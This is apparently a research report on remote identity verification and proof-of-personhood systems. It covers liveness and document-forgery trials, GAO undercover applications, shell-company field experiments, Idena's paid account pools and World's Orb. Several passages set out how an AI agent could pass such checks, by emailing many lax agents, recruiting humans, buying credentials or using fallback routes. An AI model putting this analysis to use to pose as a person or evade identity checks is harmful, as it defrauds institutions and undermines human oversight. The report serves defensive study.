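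The supplier can matter more than the method. In the first round's liveness test, which involved more than 1,200 presentation attacks, two active and two passive products stopped every attack. The median product accepted 2% of the fakes that used screens and printouts, but one product accepted 88%.

Face matching gave the best results, which is consistent with NIST's continuing evaluation. In that evaluation, the leading algorithms reject well under 1% of genuine pairs of good visa and border photographs when set to accept about one impostor in a million. Impostors are more likely to be accepted if they resemble the victim. In the 2025 trial, the median product's false acceptance rate was 11 times higher for impostors demographically similar to the victim, and only seven of the 16 products kept that rate acceptably low.

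Accurate face matching offers little protection against deepfakes. If an AI copies the victim's face well, the face should match the document, so stopping the attack depends on detecting that the video is fake.

### Honest users who fail

Each test also rejects some genuine users, so requiring several tests usually rejects more of them. If the document test, face match and liveness check each accept 96% of genuine users, and their errors are independent, the whole process accepts only about 88% (0.96³). According to Vemury, only 5% of more than 3,000 product combinations in the first DHS round verified at least 90% of genuine users.

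In a US General Services Administration study, 3,991 people tried five complete identity verification products on their own phones (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*). One product rejected 10.5% of them, three rejected between 14% and 16%, and one rejected 53.1%. These figures may be too low, since they leave out people who gave up before finishing all five. The study did not report how many fraudulent attempts the products stopped, so a high rejection rate is not evidence of better security.

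One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than it rejected participants overall. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often. In the first DHS round, active liveness products failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over.

In 2019 NIST found that many face-matching algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two people if they were Asian or African American than if they were white. A bank using such an algorithm would protect some customers much less than others against impostors.

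Lighting can affect the result of a liveness check as much as the user does. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive liveness products on 634 volunteers, using three models of phone. The suppliers had set their products to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, seven products kept false rejections below 3% on every phone. Only four met that standard when volunteers took their own selfies with an automatic app, and only one met it in dim light. One product that rejected nobody in office light rejected 66% of users in dim light on the phone where it performed worst.

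False rejections give suppliers a commercial reason to loosen their settings, because a bank notices the customers it loses sooner than the impostors it lets in. Banks can instead send rejected applicants to a human reviewer or a branch, but the system's security then also depends on those checks.

### AI-made documents and faces

Underground services already sell fake documents that they advertise as AI-made. Das and colleagues tested whether publicly available models could recognise such documents. They used AI to replace the details and photographs on 140 identity cards, printed the results on plastic and photographed them with four devices, producing 560 images. They gave nine models these images and 136 images of genuine documents.

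At their default settings, the models accepted between 24% and 37% of the fakes. When Das and colleagues adjusted them to accept only 1% of fakes, every model rejected at least 73% of the genuine documents. When they allowed 5% of fakes through, the best model, GPT-5, still rejected 32% of the genuine documents.

*FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with digitally altered cards. The researchers designed and printed 362 fictional identity cards, photographed or scanned them, and used AI tools to change faces and text in the images. At a setting meant to accept 10% of altered cards, four open detectors rejected close to half of the genuine ones.

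Neither experiment measures how well a bank's supplier would detect fakes. The four detectors in *FantasyID* were built to find altered or AI-generated images in general, and the chatbots that Das and colleagues tested had no special training for the task. In competitions, systems trained on companies' private collections of documents have clearly beaten those trained on public data. But newer image generators may make fakes harder to detect. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that existing detectors do worse on high-quality images from recent models such as GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2.

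*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) examines the output of several image generators as a document specialist would. It concludes that the generators copy a document's general look but not its forensic detail, such as the texture left by particular inks and printing methods. The study is qualitative and gives no error rates.

The two views are compatible, because a specialist holding the card has more evidence than a remote check provides. An ordinary phone photograph does not show ultraviolet inks or raised surfaces, so a forger only has to reproduce what the camera can record. Blur or compression may hide some of the remaining mistakes.

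There is less evidence on AI-made faces. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites research in which an animated face made from a single photograph got past commercial liveness systems, and reports that later security tests of commercial suppliers had similar results. These findings show that such products can fail, but a few successful demonstrations cannot establish how often.

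### How well people do

Human reviewers usually take over when software gives an unclear result, but people are bad at matching strangers' faces. In 2014 David White and co-authors asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. In a further test they did no better than students, and officers with longer experience were no more accurate. But some officers were very accurate, so White's team recommended selecting staff for this ability.

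Software now makes far fewer errors than people on good photographs, although no one has tested both on exactly the same task at a passport counter. People can still help. A NIST-led study in 2018 found that combining one trained forensic examiner's judgement with a leading algorithm's output gave better results than combining the judgements of two examiners.

People are also poor at spotting deepfakes. In 2024, Alexander Diel and co-authors combined the results of 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, and the margin of error included the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy for video was about 57%. Training and help from AI raised accuracy to about 65%. Most of the fakes came from older generators, so people may well do worse now.

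A live video interview therefore offers less protection than it seems to. The interviewer can ask unexpected questions, but AI systems can answer those too, and the interviewer sees only the images that the applicant's device sends.

Meeting in person removes that channel, because the applicant no longer controls the camera. The official can also handle the document and examine it under special lighting. Most importantly for AI, someone has to turn up. An officer who makes the error behind White's 14% figure lets in the wrong person, but that person is still human. A passport counter can thus be an excellent test of whether a human is applying even when it is a poor test of which one, and an AI would need to recruit someone to get past it.

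### Signed chips and digital wallets

A modern passport has a chip that stores the holder's details and portrait with the issuing state's digital signature. A passport reader checks the signature using the state's public key, and any change to the data makes the signature invalid. Many chips also hold a secret key that never leaves the chip, so the reader can detect a copy by sending a challenge that only a chip with the key can answer.

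Checking the chip largely settles whether the document is genuine, however good image generators become. Nobody can get a valid chip for an invented person without deceiving or corrupting the issuer. The portrait stored on the chip should also make face matching more reliable, since 55% of the errors in the first DHS matching trial arose when software tried to extract the face from a picture of the document.

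Das and colleagues note that chips need a suitable reader, that many remote services cannot use them, and that an attacker may be able to relay a genuine chip's signals from elsewhere. Most US driving licences have no such chip, so an American bank that insisted on one would exclude many customers. If the bank also accepts a photograph of the licence, forgers will use that option instead.

The chip also cannot show who is holding the passport. A thief with a stolen passport and a deepfake of its owner only has to pass the liveness check, and the signature makes the rest of the application more convincing. The signature doesn't prove that the issuer's information was correct, either. If a passport office accepts the wrong person's photograph, every later check against the chip will repeat that mistake.

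State digital wallets, including mobile driving licences, use signatures in the same way and usually tie the credential to a key stored in the phone. A website can then confirm a name or age without photographing a document or a face. This avoids the errors measured in the DHS trials, but the website must rely on the phone's lock as evidence that a person is present. It receives the same valid signature whether owners approve a request for themselves or on behalf of an AI agent, and someone else who knows the owner's PIN may be able to produce that signature too.

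## Undercover tests with fictitious applicants

In undercover tests, investigators apply to a real institution in the name of someone who does not exist and record what they get. Laboratory trials measure how often a single component accepts a forgery, while undercover tests also cover the call centre, the busy staff and the procedure for applicants whose check was inconclusive.

### Subsidised health insurance

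The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has repeatedly applied for health insurance in the names of invented people. Under the Affordable Care Act, people can buy private policies through online marketplaces, and the federal government pays part or all of the premium for those with qualifying incomes. The government pays the insurer, so a fictitious applicant who is approved gets coverage but no cash.

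GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2015) covers the first round of tests, its testimony to Congress covers the second, and its *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2016) covers the third. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) gives preliminary results from the two latest rounds.

| Coverage year | Fictitious applications | Approved at first | What else happened |
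|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, online or by phone | 12 | 11 | Subsidies came to about $30,000 a year |
| 2015 | 10 | 10 | Eight had failed the online identity check |
| 2016 | 15 | 15 | Three policies never took effect because payments did not go through |
| Late 2024 | 4 | 4 | Subsidies came to about $2,350 a month |
| 2025 | 20 | 19 | 18 policies were still active in September 2025 |

The 20 identities in the last row include the four from late 2024. Two dropped out. GAO gave up on one application when the insurance broker handling it stopped replying, and the marketplace cancelled the other policy because GAO had not sent a document it wanted as evidence of citizenship. Neither dropped out because someone recognised that the applicant was invented.

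The automated checks often worked. Two of the late-2024 applicants used the government's own website, which asks questions based on the applicant's credit report. Both failed, as GAO expected, because invented people have no credit report. The marketplace then let them submit identity documents instead, and cleared both based on counterfeits. The other two applied through brokers, whose software correctly flagged their Social Security numbers as unverified. After the brokers spoke to the marketplace's call centre, those applications went through too.

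So the fallback procedure largely determined the result. The marketplace cannot simply abolish it, because plenty of genuine people have no credit history either.

The programme's rules also make approval easier. GAO explains that a marketplace must grant coverage based on the applicant's own statements while it resolves mismatches with government records. For the late-2024 applicants, coverage ended before their documents were due. In one case, the marketplace confirmed an applicant's income from documents that GAO had never submitted. Brokers also have a reason to persist with difficult applications, because insurers pay them for enrolments. A bank could lose money on a false customer, so these approval rates probably overstate how easily an invented person could get a loan.

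Twenty applications is also a very small sample. GAO did not choose them at random, and it warns against generalising from them. Even in a random sample of 20 false applications, 19 approvals would be consistent with a true approval rate as low as 75%.

GAO also analysed enrolment records and found that more than 29,000 Social Security numbers each received over a year's worth of subsidised coverage in 2023. The most heavily used number had more than 125 policies. Officials told GAO that the marketplace allows repeat enrolments under the same number so that victims of identity theft can still get insurance. About 19,000 other numbers matched those of dead people but had different names and birth dates, which could indicate synthetic identities. Typing errors and faulty death records may account for some of these cases.

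### When a broker acts for the customer

The marketplace has also for years let human brokers fill in applications on their customers' behalf, provided they get consent first. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) found that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal marketplace, does not verify this consent before the broker acts. Brokers generally just attest that they have it. Confirmed complaints about unauthorised enrolments or plan changes more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

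CMS had tightened its controls in 2024. If a broker submits an application without a verifiable Social Security number, or wants to take over another broker's customer, the customer must now join a call with the broker and the call centre. But the call centre checks the customer's identity by asking for details such as name, address and date of birth, which may be public. CMS officials told GAO that people had posed as customers on these calls.

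Stricter login rules for brokers seem to have worked better. CMS had noticed broker accounts that submitted more than 800 enrolments in a day, a possible sign that several people were sharing a login. The brokers had all passed identity checks long before, but in March 2024 CMS began requiring them to log in again every 12 hours instead of every 30 days. It also required their user details on the outside websites they work through to match their marketplace login. Officials then saw a large fall in the number of sessions.

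GAO recommended stronger controls on consent and suggested sending the customer a one-time passcode, as marketplaces in California, Georgia and New Mexico do. The health department says it is preparing such a requirement. A passcode should protect real customers from brokers they never hired, and it could also confirm that a person has authorised an AI agent. It would do little to stop someone from inventing a customer, because that person would supply the phone number and receive the code.

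The government has also been removing people who are already enrolled. Appleby (2026), in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some*, reports that an anti-fraud drive cancelled about 760,000 people's coverage and that officials later restored some of it. The reversals suggest that the drive removed some eligible people. When an institution approves applicants first and checks them later, its false rejections also come later, when customers may already be relying on the policy.

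### Passports

Unlike the insurance tests, GAO's passport tests required an investigator to walk into a post office or passport office and hand over the papers.

GAO's *Department of State* (2009) describes an investigator who applied for four passports under four names, using counterfeit or fraudulently obtained documents, and received a genuine passport each time. One application gave the Social Security number of a man who had died in 1965. Another gave the number of a fictitious five-year-old, although the applicant claimed to be 53. The State Department issued one passport on the day of the application and the others within eight days. The investigator then used one of the passports to get through airport security.

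A second round in 2010 used seven applications. According to Kutz (2010), in *State Department*, the department issued five passports and refused two. It recovered two of the five from the mail before they reached GAO, so investigators received three.

Several clerks compared the application with the birth certificate and driving licence line by line. But this only tests whether the documents agree with each other, and a forger who makes all of them can ensure that they do. Under the NIST guidelines, this is a failure of validation.

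Validation also caught the two applications that failed. An examiner became suspicious of one application as a whole, and the other stood out because its Social Security number was newly issued. Both reached the same fraud manager, and a check with Florida's records office exposed a counterfeit birth certificate. Once the department realised that GAO was testing it, staff searched the remaining applications by face and found the two passports still in the mail.

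The three passports that GAO received all carried a photograph of the same investigator. The department had face-recognition software that could have detected this, but did not use it when deciding on the applications. Each clerk saw a real person whose papers appeared to be in order, and no clerk could tell that the same person had applied elsewhere under another name.

The department issued nine passports in 11 attempts across both rounds. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 48% to 98%, again assuming a random sample. The tests are also more than 15 years old. The department revoked the four passports from the first round and subscribed to weekly updates of death records. GAO lists its recommendation on training for clerks as implemented. No comparable recent test shows how much these changes helped.

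### Anonymous companies by email

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran a much larger test on a private industry. Company-formation agents set up companies for clients and sell shell companies, which have no business of their own. International KYC standards call for agents to identify each company's real owner.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted a company without revealing who would own it. The study draws on more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries. The researchers and their assistants wrote under 21 invented identities, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some of the invented customers looked harmless, and others resembled corrupt officials or people financing terrorism.

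Each agent received a randomly chosen version of the request. A placebo version asked only for a confidential company. Other versions added a single element, such as a mention of international law, a mention of penalties or an offer to pay extra. Because the assignment was random, differences in replies between versions reflect the wording rather than the kind of agent who received it.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, report three such comparisons:

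- Mentioning international law had no significant effect on whether agents followed the rules.
- An offer to pay a premium made agents less likely to follow them.
- Signs of corruption led fewer agents to reply, but they also lowered compliance.

The third result is the most troubling for regulators. KYC rules are supposed to be risk-based, so agents should ask suspicious customers for more identification. Some agents apparently avoided these customers by not answering, which protects the agent but leaves the customer free to write to another one.

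*Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, analysed data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that a substantial number were willing to disregard the international standard. Firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, were significantly less compliant than firms in developing countries or tax havens. One plausible reason is that tax havens had been under international pressure for years to license and inspect their agents, while the United States required little of its own.

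That comparison is weaker evidence than the comparisons between emails, because nobody assigned firms to countries at random. Agents in rich countries may differ in size, clientele or how they answer unsolicited mail. But the cause hardly matters to someone choosing where to buy a company. A company from a rich country probably also looks more respectable to a bank than one from a notorious tax haven.

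The study measured only replies, so it may have understated compliance: an agent who asked for nothing in a first email might have demanded a passport before completing the sale. It may also have overstated compliance, because the researchers counted a proper request for identification as compliance but did not test whether the agent would have noticed a forged document. Commercial products did poorly at document inspection in government trials, so some of the compliant agents would presumably have accepted a forgery.

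Most of this evidence dates from 2011 and 2012. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) added a second round from 2020 and 2021 to compare practice with changes in the rules, bringing the total to more than 12,000 requests. Both rounds came before the United Kingdom began verifying company directors and before the United States introduced and then mostly abandoned its register of owners.

### Banks

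A shell company is of limited use without a bank account, so the same three researchers, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, went on to test banks. This required more than invented names. As they explain in the replication data for their article *Banking Bad?*, they incorporated a dozen companies around the world and used them to approach banks, varying how risky and how profitable the customer appeared.

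A published summary of the results by Findley and colleagues reports that banks responded somewhat to risks linked to the customer's country but were not easily swayed by the prospect of more revenue. The effects were small. If the finding holds, banks differ from company-formation agents, whose standards slipped when a customer offered to pay more. Banks have more to lose from a penalty, and an employee who wants a customer's business usually needs the compliance department's approval to accept it.

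Both experiments deceived firms that had not agreed to take part. A university ethics board cleared the company study, according to *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013). *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), which reports the bank study, defends such research as a way of holding powerful institutions to account.

### What an AI applicant could repeat

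The investigators were all human, but the company-formation agents could not have known that, because they saw only emails, which a language model can write as well as a research assistant can. An AI agent could therefore start the same correspondence, and could keep up thousands of these exchanges without a team.

The number of attempts matters because an applicant can choose among thousands of firms, and a refusal from one does not normally reach the others. Suppose that one email in 20 led to a company with no questions about identity (an invented figure). An applicant would then need about 20 emails on average, and even a rate of one in 200 would require little effort. Limits on retries do not help, since each firm sees only one attempt. Regulators therefore learn less from average compliance across the industry than from whether any lax firms remain.

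The results of the insurance tests apply less fully to AI. An AI can fill in a web form and can now hold a telephone conversation, so a call centre cannot establish that a caller is human by asking for a name, an address and a date of birth. But some applications also required identity documents, which an AI would have to forge, and GAO's late-2024 tests did not involve the selfie and liveness checks that many banks use.

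In the bank study, someone first had to own real companies. An AI that obtained a company from a careless formation agent would still face a bank with its own duty to identify the beneficial owner, so both the agent and the bank would have to make a mistake.

If an AI recruited someone to apply for a passport under a false name, that person's photograph would remain in government files under that name. If the passport office searches its files by face before issuing a passport, the recruit can safely apply only once, and only if they have never held a passport of their own. The office evidently did not catch repeat applicants in 2008, when one investigator obtained passports under four identities.

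## How proof-of-personhood systems have fared in use

Proof-of-personhood systems are designed to catch people who apply more than once, as GAO's passport investigator did. Some have run for years with real users and money at stake.

*Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, is the most detailed public audit of a proof-of-personhood system. It covers Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, up to May 2022. Idena aimed to give each verified person one account, one vote and one share of newly issued tokens. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman hold its tokens. They had reason to present it favorably, so the paper's account of Idena's failure is more convincing than its statement that Idena's puzzles kept bots out.

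### Six puzzles in two minutes

Every one to three weeks, at a time fixed in advance, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes. Each puzzle showed four pictures in two orders, and the participant had to pick the order that told a story, such as flour turning into pancakes. Newcomers needed an invitation and four successful sessions to reach the highest status.

All the sessions were held at once, so nobody could finish one account's puzzles and then start on another's. This met one of Douceur's conditions for limiting Sybil attacks. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotes alone, that an unusually quick solver could manage two accounts, or very rarely three.

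Idena also tried to stop people from selling accounts. Anyone with an account's private key controls it, and a seller can always keep a copy. Idena therefore locked 20% of everything an account earned. Anyone with the key could withdraw this stake, but doing so destroyed the account's verified status. A buyer therefore risked paying for an account only for the seller to withdraw the stake a minute later. The buyer would also have to pass the puzzles every few weeks to keep the account.

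The puzzles apparently worked against software. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create false accounts during the period, which fits the test scores of the time. Siddarth and colleagues put the accuracy of AI teams in 2020 at 60% to 76%, compared with 95% for people. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) reports 77.9% for the best single model tested and 85.2% for a combination of 15 models.

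Idena's highest status requires 92% accuracy over at least 24 puzzles. If the puzzles were independent, the combined models would get at least 23 out of 24 right about 11% of the time, and an average person about 69% of the time. The lower "verified" status, which also came with a vote, required only 75%, which the best single model met on average. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Idena began adding noise to its pictures in August 2022 to make them harder for software to recognise.

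### People paid to pass

Real people passed Idena's sessions, but many of them did not control their accounts afterwards. As the network grew, groups of accounts began sending their rewards to a single address at the same moment. The money then went to cryptocurrency exchanges and never returned to the accounts. The regularity of the transfers suggested that one program was operating all the accounts, which required their private keys. Altered versions of Idena's software that hid the keys from participants also appeared.

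In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about running a "human pool". More than 500 people had agreed to attend sessions, or recruit others to attend, for payment in local currency.

Running a pool could be very profitable. The median reward per account was $14 a round, falling to about $2 when the token price was low. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate median hourly pay at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where large pools operated. If a session took 15 minutes including preparation, an operator paying those wages would have paid each participant 18 to 55 cents. Nobody outside the pools knows what participants received. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part, and it is unclear whether they were paid or thought they were playing a game.

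Ohlhaver and colleagues call this "puppeteering" and distinguish two degrees. A strong puppet does not know that the account has a private key, so only the operator controls the account. A semi-strong puppet has the key but does not understand what it is for, and shares it with the operator. Semi-strong puppets can take their accounts back if they realise what the key does. In one case, an operator complained of theft after someone, apparently a participant, used a key to withdraw the stake and the pool's rewards.

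That risk gave operators a reason to keep participants from seeing the key. The locked stake protected the network against sales by people who understood what they were selling, but not against the use of strong puppets, who could not withdraw the stake without the key.

### Remedies that did not work

Idena added watermarks to its puzzle sessions in December 2020, partly to alert participants who didn't know what they were involved in. Few of them reclaimed their accounts, and the operators' pools of accounts kept growing. Expelling the known pools would not have removed the hidden ones, and the expelled operators could have returned under other names. Discussions about improving the software were also unreliable. One participant who asked for a better mobile version in 2021 turned out to be an Indonesian operator with more than 1,400 paid accounts.

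In March 2021 Idena decided to recognize the pools officially. Accounts could now delegate to a pool, which ran one node (a computer that helps operate the network) for all of them. The operator no longer needed participants' private keys, and the pool's membership became public.

Delegation also made pools more profitable. Suppose that an operator has *a* accounts. Each earns *c* from the puzzle sessions and *m* from helping to run the network, and costs *t* for the participant's time. A node costs *n*. The operator's profit changed from

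a(c + m − t − n)

to

a(c + m − t) − n

An operator with 500 accounts now paid for one node instead of 500. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of the network in pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61%, while the share outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%.

The new rules did limit the pools' political power, because each pool had only one vote no matter how many accounts it held. Large pools ended up with 61% of accounts but about 2.4% of votes.

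### Who controlled the accounts

The public membership lists let researchers estimate how much of the network the pool operators controlled. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. Every one showed signs that someone other than the participants had the keys. Accounts in the same pool joined or closed at the same time or in quick succession. With minor exceptions, they also gave rewards earned before joining to the operator, who had not yet provided any service when those rewards were earned. When an account closed, its stake went to the operator.

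Some pools also sent money to one another. Treating those as one business reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities. The table shows the network in May 2022.

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside pools | 27% | 18% |
| All pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| The 23 entities | at least about 40% | about 48% |
| The three largest entities | about 19% | about 24% |

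The last two rows overlap with the row for large pools. Outside control may have been more extensive, because the study left out 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of accounts. It also could not detect an operator whose accounts never officially joined a pool.

Pool operators objected that they were selling a useful service. Earning the full reward meant keeping a computer running all the time, updating its software and converting tokens into local money, and an informed participant might gladly pay someone else to do this. Some participants who had learned how the system worked returned to their pools. The transactions look the same whether the participant is a satisfied customer or doesn't know the account exists.

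Ohlhaver and colleagues reply that a custody business of this size would have left other traces. They found no advertising for such services, no lawsuits and no complaints from underpaid customers, although operators complained loudly about their own losses. Operators controlling about 14% of accounts admitted paying people to attend. These admissions are good evidence that operators recruited people. The lack of customer complaints is weaker evidence against a custody business, because a satisfied customer in Indonesia would have had little reason to post in Idena's forums.

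The dispute matters a great deal in judging whether the operators exploited people, but much less in judging whether a check ties an account to a person. Even an informed customer who hands over a private key lets someone else control the account, and other users cannot tell.

The problem may be smaller in systems that don't pay their members than it was in Idena. Idena's rewards covered the cost of recruiting people, so operators could make a profit without using the accounts for anything else. Without rewards, an operator must rent people's credentials with money from another source, such as fraud or advertising.

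In May 2022 Idena ended equal rewards and began basing them partly on the size of each account's stake. Participants outside the pools still held about 89% of the votes, which let them pass the change.

### World and the Orb

World, called Worldcoin until 2024, is the largest proof-of-personhood system. Its main developer is Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, founded with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern. World checks people's bodies rather than their ability to solve puzzles, so better language models do not directly weaken the check.

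An applicant looks into the Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs the face and eyes. Software turns the pattern of the irises into a string of numbers called an iris code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If nothing matches closely enough, the applicant receives a verified World ID on their phone. World says that the Orb deletes the images after sending an encrypted copy to the phone. Since 2024, World has protected the iris codes with secure multi-party computation, which lets several computers compare codes together without any of them holding a readable code.

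World has to keep data derived from each iris to recognise people who come back. With 17.9 million people enrolled, the false match rate must be below about one in 18 billion comparisons for the system to turn away fewer than one honest applicant in a thousand.

When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof and a nullifier, which show that the holder is a verified person who has not used that service before. Tinder uses such proofs to let people show that a real person is behind a profile, and World offers artists a tool for reserving concert tickets for verified humans, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

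World's user numbers can include people who have the app, or even a World ID, but have never visited an Orb. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reports that the project announced 26.1 million World IDs in April 2025 but had verified only 12.35 million of the holders. A service that accepts any World ID therefore gets much weaker evidence of personhood than one that requires an Orb scan.

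World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. By February 2026 the total had passed 17 million, and World's app had nearly 40 million users. The company put the verified total at about 17.9 million for April 2026, according to Axios. The total grew by roughly half a million people a month, and at that pace World would need more than 150 years to reach its goal of a billion users.

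### Buying and renting a World ID

Sellers were offering World credentials before the system left its test phase in July 2023. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports from that year of Chinese social media and shopping sites carrying offers of credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. One report alleged that the price had once been $30. An AI agent that needs a single account could easily afford that, and a buyer who could keep the credential indefinitely would pay only once.

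One of the two main countermeasures Tools for Humanity planned was to let people replace their World ID by returning to an Orb, which would invalidate the old one. A seller could then take the money and cancel the credential, which should lower the price buyers offer. Idena's stake discouraged sales in a similar way. In December 2023 the company had not yet introduced replacement but called it a priority for 2024.

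The other measure was to check the user's face at login, and World launched a face comparison feature in September 2024. This stops a buyer from using the credential without the original holder. But the company acknowledged in its white paper that it cannot guarantee that a phone under the user's control is running the right software or sending a genuine camera picture. The system is therefore open in principle to the injection attacks that also threaten remote bank checks. The company also wrote in the white paper that it expected determined attackers to fool or compromise some Orbs.

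Idena's history suggests that if the face check works, operators may start paying people for their continuing cooperation instead. This happened in Idena after the system had made outright sales unattractive. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore see a trade in credentials as a sign that a system has not yet reached this harder problem.

Nobody knows how often people now rent out World IDs. World appears to have had no audit comparable to Idena's, and one would be harder to carry out. Investigators found Idena's pools by following public transactions between accounts, but World deliberately prevents outsiders from linking a person's activity across services. This protects honest users from tracking, but it would also help an operator hide many rented identities.

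### Orders from regulators

World has given many new users its own cryptocurrency for enrolling, and has paid the contractors who run Orbs for each person they sign up. These payments helped World grow but also caused much of its trouble with privacy regulators.

| Place | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | August 2023 | Suspended enrolment |
| Spain | March 2024 | Ordered a three-month halt and blocked use of the data |
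| Portugal | March 2024 | Ordered a temporary halt, citing data from minors and the lack of a way to withdraw consent |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Found that data collection broke privacy law |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Ordered deletion of biometric data collected there |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | Suspended operations temporarily after public complaints |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Ordered an end to all collection and processing of personal data |
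| Thailand | November 2025 | Ordered an end to iris scanning and deletion of data from 1.2 million people |

Kenya's first suspension of World ended after police dropped their investigation in June 2024. The Philippine regulator held that World's offer of money invalidated people's consent. World disputed this, citing its encryption and rapid deletion of images, and said it would ask the regulator to reconsider.

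Deletion orders can conflict with the promise of one identity per person. If World erases someone's iris code, the Orb can no longer recognise them and they could enrol again as a new person. Unless World also cancelled the old World ID, that person could hold two. The Thai order alone covers the equivalent of about 7% of World's verified users. Keeping the codes would prevent repeat enrolment, but World would then retain biometric data that a regulator has ruled it should not have.

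### The offer to banks

On 18 October 2026 World launched a version of its system for banks and financial firms, its first product for a particular industry. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, reports that the new version combines three existing products: the World ID app, a deepfake check for Zoom calls, and a way for people to lend their credentials to AI agents. World named Bain Capital, VanEck Funds and two other companies as design partners, but did not name any bank that uses the product.

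In the Zoom check, a participant's phone takes a picture, the app compares it with the encrypted Orb record made at enrolment, and a blue badge appears on the call, as Jeff John Roberts explains in the Fortune newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). Roberts describes the badge as a sign that people are human and are who they claim to be. But an Orb scan does not establish anyone's name, so confirming who someone is requires other evidence, such as an employer's record of which employee enrolled.

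For the same reason, a bank could not meet its KYC duties with an Orb scan alone. The scan could supplement the bank's document check by making it harder for one person to apply under several names, but only if every applicant had to be scanned.

Employees are easier to start with than customers. A firm can install an Orb in its office and have staff scan their eyes, as the financial companies in World's announcement plan to do. A bank that asked the public to do the same would lose most applicants to competitors.

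### Vouching for other members

Proof of Humanity relies on its members' judgement instead of special hardware. An applicant submits a video and a refundable deposit, and at least one verified member must vouch for them. Any verified member then has several days to challenge the application. If Kleros, an online court, finds that the applicant broke the rules, the challenger receives the deposit.

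The deposit pays people to look for fraud, which neither Idena nor World does in the same way. Challengers may recognise a face that has appeared before, but they can't tell from a genuine video of a new face that someone else will control the account. One case before Kleros concerned a member accused of "sock puppeteering", or running accounts that appear to belong to other people, though a single case does not show how common this is.

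Better AI video also weakens vouching more than it weakens Orb scans. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that checks by other members are vulnerable to deepfakes, whereas biometric systems risk leaking data that people cannot change. In Proof of Humanity, an applicant with a convincing fake video also needs a member's endorsement, but one dishonest member can provide it. Raising the deposit would discourage false applications but also keep out people who cannot spare the money.

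### Who has a credential, and who cannot get one

Most people have no proof-of-personhood credential. World's April 2026 figure of 17.9 million people is about 0.2% of the world's population. Axios cites roughly 1.1 million for North America, or two to three people in every thousand. A general website that required a verified World ID would lose nearly all its visitors.

Services therefore tend to make the credential optional or use it for one feature. An optional credential does little to stop an AI agent, which can sign up without one. It becomes a barrier only if other users avoid accounts that lack it, or if the service reserves something valuable, such as concert tickets, for verified people.

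In October 2026 World made its World ID app available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. Someone who lives far from an Orb can install the app and still be unable to pass the check.

Credentials based on government documents could spread faster because most adults already have a document, but they would still exclude many people. The World Bank estimated from 2021 data that about 850 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population, had no official proof of identity. One of the strongest arguments for biometric enrolment is that an iris scan can include people without papers, provided that they can reach an Orb and it can read their eyes.

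Idena required no documents or special equipment, but it excluded people in other ways. During the study period, its sessions began at 13:30 UTC, which is early morning in California and late evening in Japan. Participants also needed an invitation, a reliable internet connection and eyesight good enough for picture puzzles.

A service that must be open to everyone will need another route for people who cannot get its preferred credential. An AI agent or its operator can also apply through that route, as GAO's fictitious insurance applicants did after failing the online check.

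## Criminal cases involving synthetic identities and recruited humans

Some criminals, like an AI trying to open a bank account, cannot apply as themselves. Police may be looking for them, sanctions may bar them, or they may live in an ineligible country. They have to invent an applicant or find someone else to apply. Court cases show how long such arrangements can last when money is at stake.

### Invented people

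In ordinary identity theft, a criminal poses as a real person, who may notice a strange bill and complain. In synthetic identity fraud, the criminal invents a person, often using some genuine details, such as the Social Security number of a child who won't need it for years.

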